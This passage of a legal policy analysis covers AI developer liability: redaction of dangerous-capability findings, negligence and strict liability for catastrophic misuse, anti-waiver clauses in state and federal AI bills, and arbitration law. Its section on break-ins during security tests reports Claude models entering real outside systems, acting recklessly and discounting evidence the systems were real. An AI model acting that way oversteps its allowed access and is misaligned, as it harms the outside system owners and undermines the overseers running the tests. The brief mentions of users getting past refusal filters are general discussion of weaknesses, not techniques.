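**Deployers** get no separate notice under either law and can only read the public report. The duty to warn may entitle them to more, especially if they buy a version with weaker filters than the consumer chatbot has. Telling the repair app's owner that the model "passed our biological safety tests" would be a half-truth if only the version with stronger filters had passed.

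Both laws let the developer redact published documents where necessary to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or its trade secrets, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Public safety clearly justifies hiding which pathogens the testers asked about, which prompts worked, and how to get past the filters, but it rarely justifies hiding that the model crossed a danger threshold or whether the safeguards work. Those facts give an attacker little practical help, and other people need them to decide whether to trust the model.

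Disclosing even the bare finding could attract criminals to the model, which is a good reason for a short delay while the developer repairs its safeguards. The reason is stronger if anyone can already download the weights, because the developer can't recall them. But it doesn't justify withholding the finding from regulators, who can receive it in confidence. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold a finding. A developer may want to protect its testing methods, but that doesn't justify hiding an embarrassing result, and redactions that make the rest of a report misleading could also violate the ban on misleading statements.

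A sensible division of the information would look like this:

| Information | Regulators | Deployers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model crossed the danger threshold | Immediately | Before they start building on it | By the day of release |
| How well the safeguards work | Full results | Enough to know which safeguards to keep on | Summary |
| Pathogens, prompts and methods from the tests | Only officials who need them, under strict security | Withheld | Withheld |

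Current law comes close to this only in the last column, and only if the developer releases the model.

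## Preventing catastrophic misuse

Suppose the developer releases its new model in March 2027 with a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. A criminal opens an account, gets past the filter, and uses the model in an attack that kills 200 people. The criminal has no money, so the victims' families sue the developer.

The developer's terms of use hardly matter here, because it was the criminal who accepted them, not the victims. But a popular chatbot has so many subscribers that some of the victims will have accepted its terms for unrelated reasons. Disney once relied on a similar coincidence, arguing that a man whose wife had died after a restaurant meal had to go to arbitration because he had signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument in 2024 after public criticism. A court would probably reject the same argument from an AI developer, since the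 deaths had nothing to do with the victims' own use of the chatbot.

The families still have to prove under ordinary tort law that the developer owed the victims a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the deaths through that failure. A statute could also shield the developer from liability.

### Duty to strangers

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi writes that defendants seldom contest this duty. He also describes an exception: people generally have no duty to stop someone else from harming others unless, for example, they have custody of that person or have increased the danger themselves. A developer whose model gives a criminal expert-level help has arguably increased the danger.

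Judges can also decide on policy grounds that a whole category of defendants owes no duty. Car dealers, for instance, don't have to check that buyers have a driver's license. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers have no duty to stop workers from bringing COVID-19 home to their families. The infections were foreseeable, but the court feared the consequences of allowing so many lawsuits against employers.

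AI developers could argue they face the same problem, because a general-purpose model can help with almost any crime. Ramakrishnan takes this argument seriously for everyday misuse. If a model teaches a beginner to code and he later uses that skill to rob a crypto wallet, the developer shouldn't be liable merely because the model taught him. But some people in the industry seem to think developers should never be liable for misuse, a position Ramakrishnan calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

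The closest precedent for victims' families is *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax sent through the mail. His widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax came from a poorly secured Army laboratory. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to take reasonable care to keep it out of the wrong hands. It recognized this duty even though Stevens had no connection to the laboratory and the harm required a criminal's deliberate act.

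The anthrax case is a good analogy for stolen model weights but a weaker one for a chatbot, which the developer offers to the public on purpose and nearly everyone uses harmlessly. Choi expects that some courts might find that developers owe no duty to distant victims they couldn't have foreseen when they released a free service. The developer in this example would struggle to make that argument because its own tests had already shown the danger.

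A court could apply the duty only to misuse that could kill many people. This limit would exclude the coding tutor, and it would avoid the flood of lawsuits that worried the court in *Kuciemba*, at least while only a few companies can build models that make such misuse possible.

### What reasonable care requires

Ramakrishnan describes the main precautions that developers take against misuse.

| Precaution | What it does | Main weakness |
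|---|---|---|
| Testing | Shows which dangerous tasks the model can help with | People often find ways to get more out of a model after its release |
| Refusals | Train the model to turn down dangerous requests | Users can trick the model, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away |
| Access limits | Reserve risky abilities for users who have proved their identity or profession | Shut out some legitimate researchers |
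| Monitoring | Lets software and staff spot suspicious requests and suspend accounts | Works only while the developer controls access to the model |
| Security for the weights | Guards against theft by employees, hackers and foreign states | Must withstand very capable attackers |

A developer can also release a model in stages. Anthropic first gave one powerful model to selected organizations, including some that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could prepare before others had access.

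None of these precautions is reliable alone. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. A criminal getting past a system's safeguards therefore doesn't prove that the developer was careless.

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose better monitoring would cost $20 million a year and cut the annual chance of an attack causing $50 billion in harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would prevent $25 million in expected harm a year, so the developer should buy it. But if the monitoring also blocked medical research worth $10 million a year, the total burden would be $30 million and the developer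 could reasonably skip it.

Nobody can measure such small probabilities with much confidence, so a jury would probably pay more attention to what other developers do. Choi describes two standards the jury might apply. Under the usual one, reasonable care, a developer can't excuse itself by showing that the whole industry is lax, but it doesn't have to adopt research that isn't yet well established. Under customary care, which applies to doctors and lawyers, following a recognized school of practice is enough. Choi thinks customary care may suit AI better because methods change fast and experts disagree. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable conduct, and Choi suggests compiling lists of the worst practices.

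Customary care seems a poor standard for catastrophic misuse because a handful of competitors would set the custom, and they could all save money by omitting the same expensive precaution. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures instead consider extra penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable competitor used and that might have prevented it.

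Open weights make reasonable care harder to define. A developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights, so it has to take almost all of its precautions before release. But publication lets outside researchers study the model's inner workings, and it can help defenders find security flaws before criminals do. A jury might reasonably decide that those benefits justify publishing a model that finds software flaws, but not one that helps novices make biological weapons.

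### The criminal's intervening act

The developer's lawyers will argue that the criminal, not the developer, killed these people. The best answer is Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which an intervening crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made its conduct negligent. Leaving out a filter against biological weapons is careless because someone might try to make such a weapon. Choi also notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. The developer would have a better argument if someone had retrained the model so that it behaved very differently.

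The families would still face an unfavorable precedent. After the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in 1995, victims sued the manufacturer of the fertilizer allegedly used in the bomb. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), holding that the company could not have foreseen such a use of its product and that the bombers' crime broke the chain of causation. An AI developer is in a different position if its own tests have shown that a model can help make a weapon. It can also see what its customers ask for, whereas a fertilizer company rarely knows what happens to each bag. But the case shows how reluctant judges can be to hold the maker of a widely useful product liable for killings committed with it.

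The families must also show that reasonable care would have prevented the attack. The developer could reply that the criminal would have used another model or got past even a better filter. The law professor Gabriel Weil considers this requirement a serious obstacle to negligence claims, because AI models are so opaque that a victim can rarely trace an injury to a test the developer skipped.

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates judges, who often accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant was clearly negligent. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after her doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to prove that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The appeals court still ruled for her family because the overdose was negligent due to the risk of such side effects, and one had then occurred.

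This helps only if the families can show that the criminal used the model. A company that runs its own chatbot may have a record of the conversation, but a developer has no record of how people use a model they download. As Ramakrishnan points out, the need to prove causation gives developers a reason to release models for download, which is riskier. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since doing so without a good reason may itself be careless.

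Plaintiffs who win may not be paid in full either. In California, each defendant owes only its own share of noneconomic damages, such as those for the loss of a relative's companionship. A jury could assign most of the blame, and therefore most of those damages, to a criminal who can't pay.

### Break-ins during security tests

AI models can also harm strangers when no criminal is involved. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organizations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

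If a model hacks into outside systems during an internal test, the owners of those systems have not waived any claims by contract. They have a plausible negligence claim, because anyone testing a model's hacking skills should check that it can't reach the internet. In California, the developer can't use the model's autonomy as a defense. Product liability would probably not apply, since it covers products that a company sells or distributes, and a model in internal testing has not been sold or distributed.

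Suppose a break-in damages nothing, but the victim spends $300,000 finding out what happened. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law offers no remedy for an intrusion like this, which causes no tangible harm. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court refused to hold a former employee liable in tort for sending mass emails to Intel's staff, because the emails had neither damaged nor impaired the company's computers. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue over unauthorized access, but the access must be intentional, and the act rules out claims over negligently designed software. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could use the act's prohibitions to define a new duty of care for developers. Without such a duty, a company could lose its case over a model's intrusion even though it signed no waiver.

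### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil would not require victims to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, for which people are strictly liable. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity qualifies for strict liability if it isn't in common use and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that training frontier models isn't in common use because it takes so much computing power, but he accepts that the size of the risk is open to dispute.

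Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats liability as the most direct answer to the central problem that developers expose other people to risks without bearing the cost. He also thinks negligence law overlooks an important case, in which a developer takes every known precaution but is still wrong to build the model because those precautions don't make it safe enough.

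Ramakrishnan responds that releasing a model can itself be negligent. Lord Reid, a British judge, made the same point in 1951 in a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball. If people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he wrote, "it should not be played there at all". Judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide whether an activity should have been done at all, but Ramakrishnan doubts they would do so for a company that released a dangerous model it knew it couldn't control.

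Weil's proposal also fits poorly with existing law. Courts have generally applied this form of strict liability to people who use dangerous things, and have refused to extend it to sellers, such as gun dealers. Dangerous abilities may also become common as more companies develop them, which would disqualify the activity under the Restatement.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers would bear all the costs of misuse but receive only part of the benefits of legitimate use. For example, if a developer had to pay whenever someone used its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse far too often. Weil would rather have the government subsidize beneficial kinds of AI, but a general subsidy wouldn't help with this problem because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered.

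Choi adds that strict liability works best when the defendant knows how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost. If developers don't know how, strict liability penalizes them without helping anyone learn to make models safer. Choi concedes that this is no objection for people who think AI isn't ready for release.

These objections are persuasive for AI in general but weaker for a model that can design new pathogens, an ability Ramakrishnan agrees could plausibly be called abnormally dangerous. Far fewer people legitimately need that ability than need medical advice, and the developer can check who they are. A legislature could impose strict liability for a short list of such abilities. The line would be much harder to draw in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use the same skills to find flaws.

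### Punitive damages for near misses

Even strict liability can't make a developer pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes a new form of punitive damages (damages beyond what compensates the victim) for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls these accidents "nearly catastrophic".

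Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and a 1% chance of a related accident costing $50 million. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened, because a 1% chance of paying $1 billion also has an expected cost of $10 million.

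Developers might respond by preventing only the small accidents that lead to these awards. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes basing the award largely on how much preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. A developer would pay a lot if the same missing safeguard could have stopped both, and little if the two had separate causes.

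But Weil admits that liability is unlikely to be enough if near misses are rare. That is a serious limitation for biological weapons, because the first successful attack could be a catastrophe that comes without warning.

Such awards also face legal obstacles. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution limits their size. It wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be valid, and the award in the example is 20 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite an earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the justices also considered the harm the defendant's conduct might have caused. But a judge may be reluctant to approve an award based on a one-in-a-million estimate that no one can check.

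By February 2026, Weil's framework also included mandatory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College event listing (2026). In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. Now that they are emerging, Ramakrishnan is less confident in tort law and considers regulation before release urgent. One reason is that lawsuits can discourage testing, since a developer that looks for dangers may create evidence against itself.

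### Public Citizen's attempt to stop development

Rather than wait for an accident or for regulators to act, the nonprofit Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

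A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law avoids the problem of intervening crime. A judge can order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, so plaintiffs don't need to show that a particular model has killed anyone. They must still show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations by ruling that staff time spent responding to a practice can count as such a loss.

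The suit will probably struggle anyway. A judge may well think that halting an entire industry's work is a decision for legislators. The leaders' warnings also prove less than the plaintiffs need, because an activity can be risky without being unfair. They could be more useful to the families of the 200 victims, since a company whose chief executive has publicly predicted a disaster can hardly call it unforeseeable.

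### What a ban on disclaimers would add

The families signed nothing, so making the developer's duty non-disclaimable wouldn't give them a new claim, but it could change who pays. Suppose the criminal had reached the model through the repair app, whose owner had agreed to an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement. If a court ordered the developer to pay $5 million for each death, the owner would owe the developer $1 billion. A two-person company would go bankrupt, leaving the developer with nearly all of the loss. A large hospital or bank might be able to pay, and the developer would then avoid paying for its own carelessness.

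A legislature could void a deployer's promise to indemnify a developer to the extent that the developer's own failures, such as poor testing or weak security for model weights, caused the harm. The developer should still be able to recover from a deployer that switched off a filter or ignored a warning, because deployers need a reason to be careful too.

A non-disclaimable duty to monitor would also stop developers from using a contract as an excuse to regulators for not monitoring. Suppose a large customer's contract forbids the developer to store or read the customer's prompts, and someone at that company uses the model to plan an attack. The developer might tell a regulator that the contract prevented it from monitoring, but the duty would still apply. To meet it, the developer would have to either monitor in a way that protects the customer's privacy, such as with automated checks that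 store only suspicious requests, or withhold the model's most dangerous abilities from that customer.

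## Anti-waiver clauses in AI bills and the limits set by arbitration law

Several bills would void a deployer's promise to pay for a developer's failures. They use an anti-waiver clause, which voids contract terms that give up rights under the statute containing it.

The best-known American model is the anti-waiver clause in the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, which voids "any contract, rule, regulation, or device whatsoever" meant to exempt a railroad from liability under the act. Some railroads ran relief funds for injured workers and treated anyone who accepted the benefits as having released the company. In 1912 the US Supreme Court applied the clause to one of these funds. Workers still have to prove that the railroad was negligent, and they can settle a claim after an accident, but they can't give it up in advance.

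An AI statute could copy the railroad clause almost word for word. But that clause works because the same act lets injured workers sue, and most of the AI bills don't let victims sue.

### SB 1047 and the early RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have voided any contract term meant to "waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement" of liability for violating the act. It would also have voided terms that shifted that liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

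If the bill had been in force when the criminal in the biological weapons example reached the model through the repair app, the attorney general could have sued the developer for damages, punitive damages and a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the penalty alone could have reached $50 million. The developer could not have made the repair app's owner reimburse any of this.

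The victims' families would have gained less. Only the attorney general could sue developers for breaking the bill's safety rules, so the families would have needed an ordinary negligence claim. If they won $1 billion, the developer could have argued that it owed the money under negligence law, not for violating the act, so its indemnity from the app's owner was still valid. The owner would have replied that the same carelessness broke both laws. It's unclear who would have won. A legislature could avoid the dispute by voiding terms that shift the cost of the harm, whichever law the victim sues under.

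The words "in exchange for" access also limit the clause, but this limit is sensible. A developer could still have bought insurance or collected an indemnity from a careless testing lab, since neither the insurer nor the lab would be taking on liability in exchange for the right to use the model.

SB 1047 also dealt with developers that might put a model in a subsidiary with few assets. It required courts to hold all affiliated companies liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. Without a rule like this, a developer that can't use a waiver could try to make itself judgment-proof instead.

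New York's RAISE Act began with nearly identical provisions. They were in section 1423 of the bill that the New York State Senate printed on March 27, 2025, and remained in the Senate's amended print, S6953-A, of June 3. The next version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), omits them. According to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025), that version dates from June 9, and both houses passed it on June 12.

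Legislators removed the anti-waiver clause three days before the vote and six months before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill. The June amendments also dropped independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. The clause was therefore already gone when Hochul later replaced the whole text with wording that Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) describes as nearly identical to California's SB 53.

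The June 9 print added two sentences that favor developers. One stated that the act gave private people no right to sue, and the other preserved a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The replacement that the New York Legislature later passed kept both sentences and dropped a rule, in place until then, that forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

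Losing the ban on cost-shifting probably matters more than losing the anti-waiver clause. Under the June 3 print, the attorney general could have fined a developer up to $10 million for a first violation but couldn't have recovered damages for victims. The clause therefore mostly protected the state's fines, along with awards of up to $10,000 for employees who suffered retaliation. A customer contract can't cancel a state's power to fine a developer anyway. Without the ban, a developer fined under the final act can try to recover the money from a deployer that signed a broad indemnity, although a court might refuse on public policy grounds.

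SB 53 overrides contracts that stop certain employees from reporting dangers, but it has no clause on liability waivers, caps or indemnities either. Both frontier AI laws that states have enacted therefore leave these terms to the general rules on public policy, consumer protection and product liability.

### The AI LEAD Act and the word "unreasonably"

Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill would let an injured person bring a federal claim against a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. It counts financial injury as harm, so the subscriber who wasted $3,000 replacing a working heater might recover the money, which American product liability law rarely allows.

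Section 201 protects these claims by barring a developer's contract with a deployer from including language that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability". The same restriction applies to either company's terms and conditions.

"Unreasonably" applies only to limits on liability, so the bill bans every waiver but allows some caps. The subscriber's $180 cap on a $400,000 injury would almost certainly fail. The $60,000 cap on the deployer's own lost revenue might survive, because businesses often divide such losses by contract and the deployer could have insured against them. For caps between those two, nobody would know until a court ruled. Britain has long applied a reasonableness test to contracts between businesses, and the St Albans council still had to fight its software supplier through two courts to defeat a £100,000 cap.

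There is a good argument for the reasonableness test, since a flat ban would also void a cap of, say, $50 million that a developer and a large bank had negotiated with full knowledge of the risks. But that argument concerns financial losses between companies and gives no reason to let anyone cap liability for a subscriber's burns. A clearer bill would ban caps on liability for bodily injury and keep the reasonableness test for other caps.

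The bill doesn't explicitly prohibit indemnities. A deployer's promise to reimburse the developer neither waives the victim's rights nor reduces what the victim can collect, so it may be outside section 201. Section 302 creates an indemnity in the opposite direction. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim can hold the deployer liable in its place. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the developer, including legal costs, though this right is worth little if the developer is insolvent.

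Section 301 creates another problem for deployers, because it lets the US and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue but doesn't mention companies. A small company that owns a repair app could use section 201 to resist a liability cap when it sues under state law, but it might be unable to sue under the act itself. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

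Section 201 goes further than most anti-waiver clauses by letting victims and attorneys general sue over the forbidden term itself. Usually a company that uses a void term risks only that a court will ignore it, since there is "no general default penalty" for using such terms (Wilf-Townsend 2025, *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*). People who read a void waiver may still believe it. Cheng, Guttel and Procaccia (2023), in *Unenforceable Waivers*, surveyed American case law and found that waivers of liability for physical harm remain in widespread use even though courts often refuse to enforce them. Some defendants kept using a waiver after a court had declared it void. A developer facing lawsuits over the term itself would have a reason to delete it.

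### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published two model bills for states in July 2026. Both would let victims sue and would explicitly void indemnities.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including any that kills 100 or more people. If one developer's models caused 100 separate deaths within 12 months, those would also count as a catastrophe, so the act could apply to a long series of gas explosions as well as to a biological attack. Victims' remedies would override contract terms that require arbitration, limit liability, or choose the court or the governing law.

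The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* applies to ordinary accidents. It declares frontier models to be products, which would settle whether the gas heater subscriber has a product liability claim if the app used a frontier model. It also voids terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law" for claims under the act.

Unless a state's anti-waiver clause also voids choice-of-law terms, developers could easily avoid it by writing contracts under the law of a state that has no such clause. But a state can bind only its own judges. A developer might sue a deployer for reimbursement elsewhere, and a judge there would have to decide whether to respect the first state's policy.

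The ARCH Act's indemnity clause has a serious flaw. It voids any contract requiring "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify or defend a developer for liability under the act. Liability insurers indemnify and defend their customers, so the clause, read literally, would void the insurance that victims of a catastrophe would need most. A judge might avoid this result by citing the bill's findings, where the stated concern is contracts that pass liability to downstream companies. Exempting insurance in the text would be much safer. The product liability bill avoids the problem by voiding only indemnities from companies in the model's "value chain", such as distributors and deployers.

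Neither bill makes an exception for a deployer that switched off a filter or ignored a warning. This omission does little harm under the product liability bill, because the developer could still ask the court to make the deployer pay its fair share. The ARCH Act, however, exempts independent deployers from liability under the act and allows contribution claims only against other developers. A reckless deployer would face liability only under some other law, such as negligence, if a victim chose to sue it.

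New York's Senate Bill 7263, introduced in 2025, takes a narrower approach. It would make a company liable if its chatbot gave advice that only a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, may give. The company could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot. This provision targets the kind of warning that helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim, rather than waivers. The word "merely" leaves unclear whether a separate, signed waiver would protect the company.

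| Text | Whose claims it protects | Terms it voids | Indemnities | Arbitration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The state's | Waivers and terms that burden enforcement | Void if given in exchange for access | Not named | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, March 27 and June 3, 2025 prints | The state's, and awards to employees | Same as SB 1047 | Same as SB 1047 | Not named | Clause removed by June 9, 2025 |
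| RAISE Act, final text | No clause | None | Not covered | Not covered | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 53 | Certain employees' right to report dangers | Terms that prevent such reports | Not covered | Not covered | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Injured individuals', and governments' | Waivers, restrictions on forum or procedure, unreasonable limits | Not named | Probably covered | Introduced in September 2025 |
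| ARCH Act | Catastrophe victims' | Liability limits, choice of court or law | Void unless from another frontier developer | Named | Model bill |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | People with product liability claims | Waivers, limits, choice of court or law | Void if from the value chain | Probably covered | Model bill |

### Laws that grant the shield

Some legislators instead want statutes that protect developers from claims. Such a statute can take away even the claims of bystanders, which a contract can't do because it binds only the people who agreed to it.

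Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026 with OpenAI's support, would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. A developer would qualify if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI argues that the bill focuses on serious risks while letting people and businesses keep using the technology.

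If that were the law, the families of the 200 people killed in the biological attack would have to prove recklessness instead of negligence. They might manage it, since the developer's own tests had revealed the danger. But if the developer had tested less, it would have known less about the danger, and recklessness would be harder to prove. A developer could also get this protection easily, because the bill's condition is about disclosure. It could meet that condition by publishing a protocol that accurately describes safeguards that don't work very well.

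The federal RISE Act offers a similar bargain on a smaller scale. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025 to shield developers from certain civil suits if they publicly disclose their models' design specifications, as PYMNTS (2025) reported. It covers tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who remain legally responsible to their clients. A patient hurt by a doctor's AI tool could sue the doctor, but often not the developer. The repair app's developer would get no protection, because the app sells advice directly to consumers.

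The RISE Act is easier to defend than the Illinois bill because a doctor can check a tool's answer, carries malpractice insurance, and needs to know how the tool fails. But only the developer can fix a defect in the model. Disclosure also creates a security risk. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* points out that publishing a model's basic instructions and known failures helps professionals use it safely but also gives attackers "a richer target map".

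A fairer bargain would also require something of the developer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, now to roughly $16 billion. In return, since 1966, regulators have been able to require nuclear companies to waive defenses against injured people's claims, including the argument that they weren't at fault. But the waivers apply only if regulators declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which they declined to do after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. An AI version should define its trigger in the statute, for example by the number of deaths, rather than leave it to an official's judgment.

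### A $100 cap and a demand for arbitration

In September 2025 a Texas mother, using the name Jane Doe, told a Senate subcommittee that her teenage son had harmed himself after using Character.AI. She said the company had forced the family into arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100, and had then refused to take part. Character.AI denied that it had offered her $100 or argued that its liability was capped at that amount. Both accounts could be true, since a company can invoke a contract's arbitration clause without yet mentioning the cap. Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act less than two weeks after her testimony.

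Minors can usually cancel their contracts, but an arbitration clause can leave disputes about that to an arbitrator. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an arbitrator, not a judge, had to decide whether a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11 could cancel the contract because of her age.

If a state responded by banning forced arbitration of claims against AI developers, the ban would probably fail. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes agreements to arbitrate enforceable except on grounds that apply to any contract, such as fraud or unconscionability. Under the US Constitution, a federal statute overrides a conflicting state one.

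The leading case is *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Vincent and Liza Concepcion had to pay $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. Their contract required individual arbitration, which ruled out a class action. California judges treated most such bans in consumer contracts as unconscionable, reasoning that hardly anyone would pursue $30 alone. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that federal law overrode the California rule because requiring class procedures interferes with the speed and informality of arbitration. The majority added that a state can't outright prohibit arbitration of a particular type of claim.

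Injury claims are no exception. West Virginia's highest court had held that nursing homes could not enforce arbitration clauses against claims for negligence causing injury or death. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. A state law against arbitrating claims over deaths caused by chatbots would be very similar to the West Virginia rule.

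If a state passed the Future of Life Institute's bills, a developer could probably still force a subscriber into arbitration. But the state's ban on liability caps should survive, because it applies to every contract whether a judge or an arbitrator hears the case. The arbitrator would have to apply it, so the subscriber could in principle still win the full $400,000. Both bills have a severability clause, which keeps the rest in force if a court strikes down one part.

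In practice, the subscriber would lose the jury, the public hearing and usually the option of joining a class action. If the arbitrator wrongly enforced the $180 cap, a court would almost certainly let the mistake stand, because judges can rarely overturn an award for an error of law.

None of this affects the bystander, who signed nothing. A dead subscriber's family may also be free to sue in court. California courts generally don't hold heirs to the dead person's arbitration agreement, and the state's highest court confirmed in *Holland v. Silverscreen Healthcare* (2025) that a couple whose son had died in a nursing facility could take their wrongful death claim to court. But a valid waiver of liability can defeat the heirs' claim even though they never signed it, so an anti-waiver clause matters more to these families than a ban on arbitration.

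### What states can still do about arbitration

California has tried to limit arbitration clauses without banning them. SB 82, which added section 1670.15 to the Civil Code, restricts the dispute terms in a consumer contract to disputes over "the use, payment, or provision" of what the contract provides, according to the text published by CalMatters. Consumers can't waive this protection. PRIA's *California SB 82* reports that the governor signed the bill.

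The law would have defeated Disney's argument that the arbitration terms of a streaming trial subscription covered a death after a restaurant meal. It would also protect victims of a biological attack who happened to subscribe to the chatbot the attacker used. It would not help the gas heater subscriber, because that injury came from using the service.

SB 82 has a better chance of surviving than a ban because it leaves companies free to arbitrate disputes about their own products and applies the same rule to clauses that choose a court. But a developer could challenge it for singling out dispute terms, since the Federal Arbitration Act lets states refuse to enforce arbitration clauses only on grounds that apply to any contract. California might answer that nobody who signs up for a chatbot really agrees to arbitrate a claim over an unrelated death, and that any contract requires consent.

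States can also penalize companies that demand arbitration and then stall, as Jane Doe says Character.AI did. Under California law, a company that drafts a consumer arbitration agreement can lose its right to arbitrate if it doesn't pay the arbitration fees within 30 days of their due date. In *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that federal law doesn't override this rule, though it excused companies whose late payment wasn't willful, grossly negligent or fraudulent.

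### What Congress can do

Congress wrote the Federal Arbitration Act and can make exceptions to it. The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act of 2022 lets a person who alleges sexual assault or harassment choose whether to be bound by an arbitration clause or class-action waiver that they accepted before the dispute. A judge, not an arbitrator, decides whether the 2022 act applies, which prevents the problem in the Snapchat case.

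Congress has protected businesses from arbitration clauses too. Since 2002, carmakers and dealers have been able to arbitrate disputes over their franchise contracts only if both sides consent after the dispute begins. Like car dealers, many deployers depend on one large supplier and can't negotiate its standard terms.

Congress has to be explicit if it wants to exempt claims from arbitration, and an ordinary anti-waiver clause isn't enough. Section 14 of the Securities Act of 1933 voids any term that binds an investor to "waive compliance" with the act. In *Wilko v. Swan* (1953), the Supreme Court held that this prevented brokers from enforcing arbitration clauses. The Court overruled *Wilko* in *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), reasoning that an investor who agrees to arbitrate gives up the right to go to court but keeps all of the act's substantive protections.

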